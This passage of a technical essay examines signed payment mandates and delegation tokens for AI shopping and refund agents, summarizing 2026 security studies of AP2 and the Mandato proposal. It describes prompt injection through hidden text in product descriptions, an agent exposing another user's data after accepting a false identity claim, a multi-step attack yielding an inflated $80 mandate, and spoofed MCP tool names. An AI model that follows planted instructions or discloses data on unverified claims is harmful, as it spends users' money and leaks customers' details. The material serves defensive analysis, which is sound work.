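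The protection mostly disappears if the employee signs an open mandate for refunds of up to $90 on any of the day's orders. Planted text could then lead the model to propose call B, and the refund server would find a valid mandate for it. The signature would prove that the employee accepted the limit, but not that they wanted this refund. AP2's documentation describes a similar risk for purchases, where a manipulated agent may choose badly but the constraints limit the harm it can do.

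### Security tests in 2026

*Whispers of Wealth* (Debi, Zhu and Gupta, January 2026) tested whether planted text could influence an AP2 shopping agent. The researchers built four cooperating agents on Gemini 2.5 Flash, using the earlier version of AP2 with the user present. In each trial, the user asked for outdoor basketball shoes.

| Condition | Trials | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary product descriptions | 10 | No unsuitable product ranked first |
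| A product description with hidden instructions | 10 | The attacker's product ranked first in all 10 |
| A user who tries to get other people's data | 10 | The system exposed another user's data in 2 |

The ranking result is strong for such a small test, but the test measured recommendations rather than purchases. A user who is present for the purchase would see the attacker's shoes before signing and could reject them. If the user will be absent, a manipulated agent could add those shoes to the list of acceptable items before the user signs the open mandate, and the user might not check every entry.

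The data exposures happened because a model accepted a user's claim to be someone else. Mandates don't prevent this because they authorize purchases, not access to stored customer details. Debi and colleagues recommend an identity check outside the model. There were only ten trials, so the true exposure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) examined version 0.2 of AP2 in August. It listed 48 threats across five ways of deploying the protocol and rated eight as high-risk in at least one deployment. The ratings average a standard severity score with a score for agent-specific risks, and involve a good deal of judgement. In the paper's worked example, planted text scores 7.2, and the threshold for high risk is 7.0. Rating one of the ten agent-specific factors half a point lower would have reduced the score to 6.9, a medium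 rating.

No complete public deployment was available, so they built their own testbed and developed five attacks that cover the high-risk threats. In one, a user asks an agent to buy a camera for no more than $50, and the merchant ends up with permission to charge $80:

1. A software update has changed the instructions of a sub-agent that compares draft mandates with the user's request. It now accepts differences that the context seems to justify.
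2. The merchant's catalog claims that a $50 purchase may need up to $80 of "headroom". Its price tool returns a range of $50 to $80 and doesn't name a payee.
3. The agent's software turns this into an open mandate with an $80 limit and no restriction on who receives the money.
4. The trusted surface presents both as normal allowances for checkout, and the user approves.
5. The merchant charges $80, and every signature is valid.

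The attack requires several failures but no forgery. The user sees the $80 limit, so this is a failure of consent, much like the one in Anthropic's experiment with approval prompts. Aviv and colleagues recommend that the trusted surface display the exact maximum, flag any missing restriction on the payee and reject a maximum above the user's limit. The last check works only if the user enters the $50 limit on the trusted surface itself, because a manipulated agent could supply the wrong figure.

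Another of their attacks exploits the tool calls around the mandates. Two competing camera stores use a payment platform whose agents and credential provider share one set of MCP tools. One store registers a price tool with almost the same name as the real one, and some of the shopping agent's requests go to it by mistake. Those requests contain live transaction identifiers, which the store uses to call tools reserved for the credential provider. The credential provider accepts the calls because they arrive over a legitimate merchant's connection. AP2 signs the mandates but not the individual tool calls, so a call doesn't prove the caller's role. Aviv and colleagues propose that every call carry a signature covering the caller's identity, its role and the transaction.

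### Tokens that name the user and the agent

Ordinary MCP calls have the same gap. Otsuka and colleagues point out that a tool call carries no verifiable reference to the user's consent, the policy decision that allowed it, or the chain of people and agents behind it. An investigator may find the refund in one log and the employee's request in another but have no reliable way to connect them.

Part of the remedy is a token that names both the user and the agent. When an agent simply uses the employee's own token, the refund server's records show only the employee. With token exchange, the agent can instead obtain a token like this:

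```
{
  "sub": "employee-17",
  "act": {"sub": "support-assistant"},
  "scope": "refunds:write"
}
```

The `sub` field identifies the employee and `act` identifies the program acting for them. The refund server could record both fields, or set a lower refund limit for agents than for employees working by hand. But the requests for both bad refunds would carry this same token.

Early IETF drafts would extend this idea. One of them, AIMS, combines existing standards to tie an agent's credentials to the person or organization that owns it. The agent also signs details of each request, such as the web address and the time, so that a thief can't reuse a stolen token. Otsuka and colleagues report that in April 2026 AIMS was an individual submission, which anyone can make, and its security section still read "TODO Security". The identity assertion draft behind Enterprise-Managed Authorization is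 also unfinished.

Neither kind of token shows that the user approved a particular refund. An OpenID standard called CIBA could help by letting an identity provider send an approval request to the user's phone after the user has left the conversation. Otsuka and colleagues doubt that it can keep up with the number of requests autonomous agents make. It seems better suited to an occasional large refund than to routine work.

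### Chains of delegation and Mandato

Agents increasingly pass work to other agents, which makes consent harder to trace. If the support assistant hands a refund to a specialized payment agent, the payment agent should receive no more authority than the assistant had. But Otsuka and colleagues say no production-ready standard lets every server in such a chain trace that authority back to a person, because no widely deployed token format carries a verifiable record of the chain and servers have no shared vocabulary for comparing permissions. For example, a server might have no way to determine whether `refunds:compensation` allows more than `refunds:write`. AP2 also leaves delegation between shopping agents for later.

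*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) proposes a design that would cover such chains and apply to any MCP tool. A person or organization signs a mandate that identifies the agent, the tools it may use and how long the mandate is valid. For each tool, the mandate can limit the arguments and set a quota. It also specifies whether a call can run automatically, needs a person's confirmation or is forbidden. A proxy between the client and the tool server checks every call without using a model and denies any call that no mandate permits.

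The shop could use it in two ways:

| Mandate | Call A: $90 to a stranger | Call B: $90 to the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Order 1182 only, up to $40, to the account that paid | Denied | Denied |
| Any order; automatic up to $40, with confirmation from $40 to $90 | Sent to a person | Sent to a person |

The narrower mandate is safer, but for every refund, someone has to look up the order and sign a new mandate. The broader one can last all day, but it relies on a person to notice the stranger's account. It also allows automatic refunds of up to $40 to anybody, because Mandato's rules test one argument at a time and can't compare an account number with the order record. Racioppi keeps the rules this simple so that people can understand every decision.

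An agent can issue a smaller mandate to another agent if its own mandate allows this. The new mandate can remove permissions, add conditions or expire sooner, but it can't add permissions or remove a requirement for confirmation. An assistant with a $40 limit could give the payment agent a $20 limit but not a $60 one. The proxy checks every signature and every step in the chain.

Under AP2, the merchant and the credential provider verify the mandates themselves, whereas under Mandato the tool server relies on the proxy to verify them and accepts connections only from the proxy. Mandato is therefore a policy gateway with signed policies, and like other gateways, it is vulnerable if an attacker takes over the proxy. The signatures add a record of who authorized each policy. The proxy also keeps a log in which each entry includes a hash of the previous one, so an auditor can usually detect later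 changes.

Mandato is still being built, and Racioppi reports a plan for testing it but no results. One target is for the check to add no more than 5% of a tool's median running time in 95% of automatic decisions. Racioppi acknowledges that a call can satisfy every rule and still be a misuse of the tool.

### What mandates cost

Users must express what they want in a mandate as limits that software can check. AP2's documentation gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets near the main stage for no more than $1,000. A mandate can include the $1,000 limit, but AP2 has no built-in constraint for "near the main stage". The agent's model would have to judge which tickets qualify and list them, and the user would have to check the list. If the user only skims it before signing the mandate, the signature is weak evidence of what they wanted.

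Tight limits also block purchases that the user would have accepted. If shipping brought the price of the shoes to $201, the credential provider would have to refuse the payment, and the agent would need a new approval. Users who get tired of repeated approvals may set looser limits, which also let planted text steer the agent into a wider range of purchases.

All parties must also understand the same format. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a shopping standard that works with AP2, uses mandates for a purchase only if both the merchant and the agent's platform declare support for them. The industry hasn't settled on one format. In September, *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (McConvey, 2026) reported that the three payment companies were trying to make such systems work together. A merchant that doesn't recognise a constraint must treat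 it as failed. This is the safe choice, but a constraint for concert seating would be useless until merchants adopted it.

Even a shared format can be misread. AP2's documentation defines payment limits in whole cents, but one of its short examples gives a maximum of 100.50, which looks like dollars. A credential provider that read a limit of 20000 as dollars instead of cents would allow payments up to 100 times larger than the user had approved.

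Mandates can also reveal information users would rather keep private. A merchant that knew the user would pay $200 might have little reason to offer the shoes for $150. AP2 reduces this risk by putting the price limit in the Payment Mandate, which the credential provider checks, and by letting the agent hide items and merchants that don't apply to the order. But a merchant may also act as its own credential provider, and would then see the limit.
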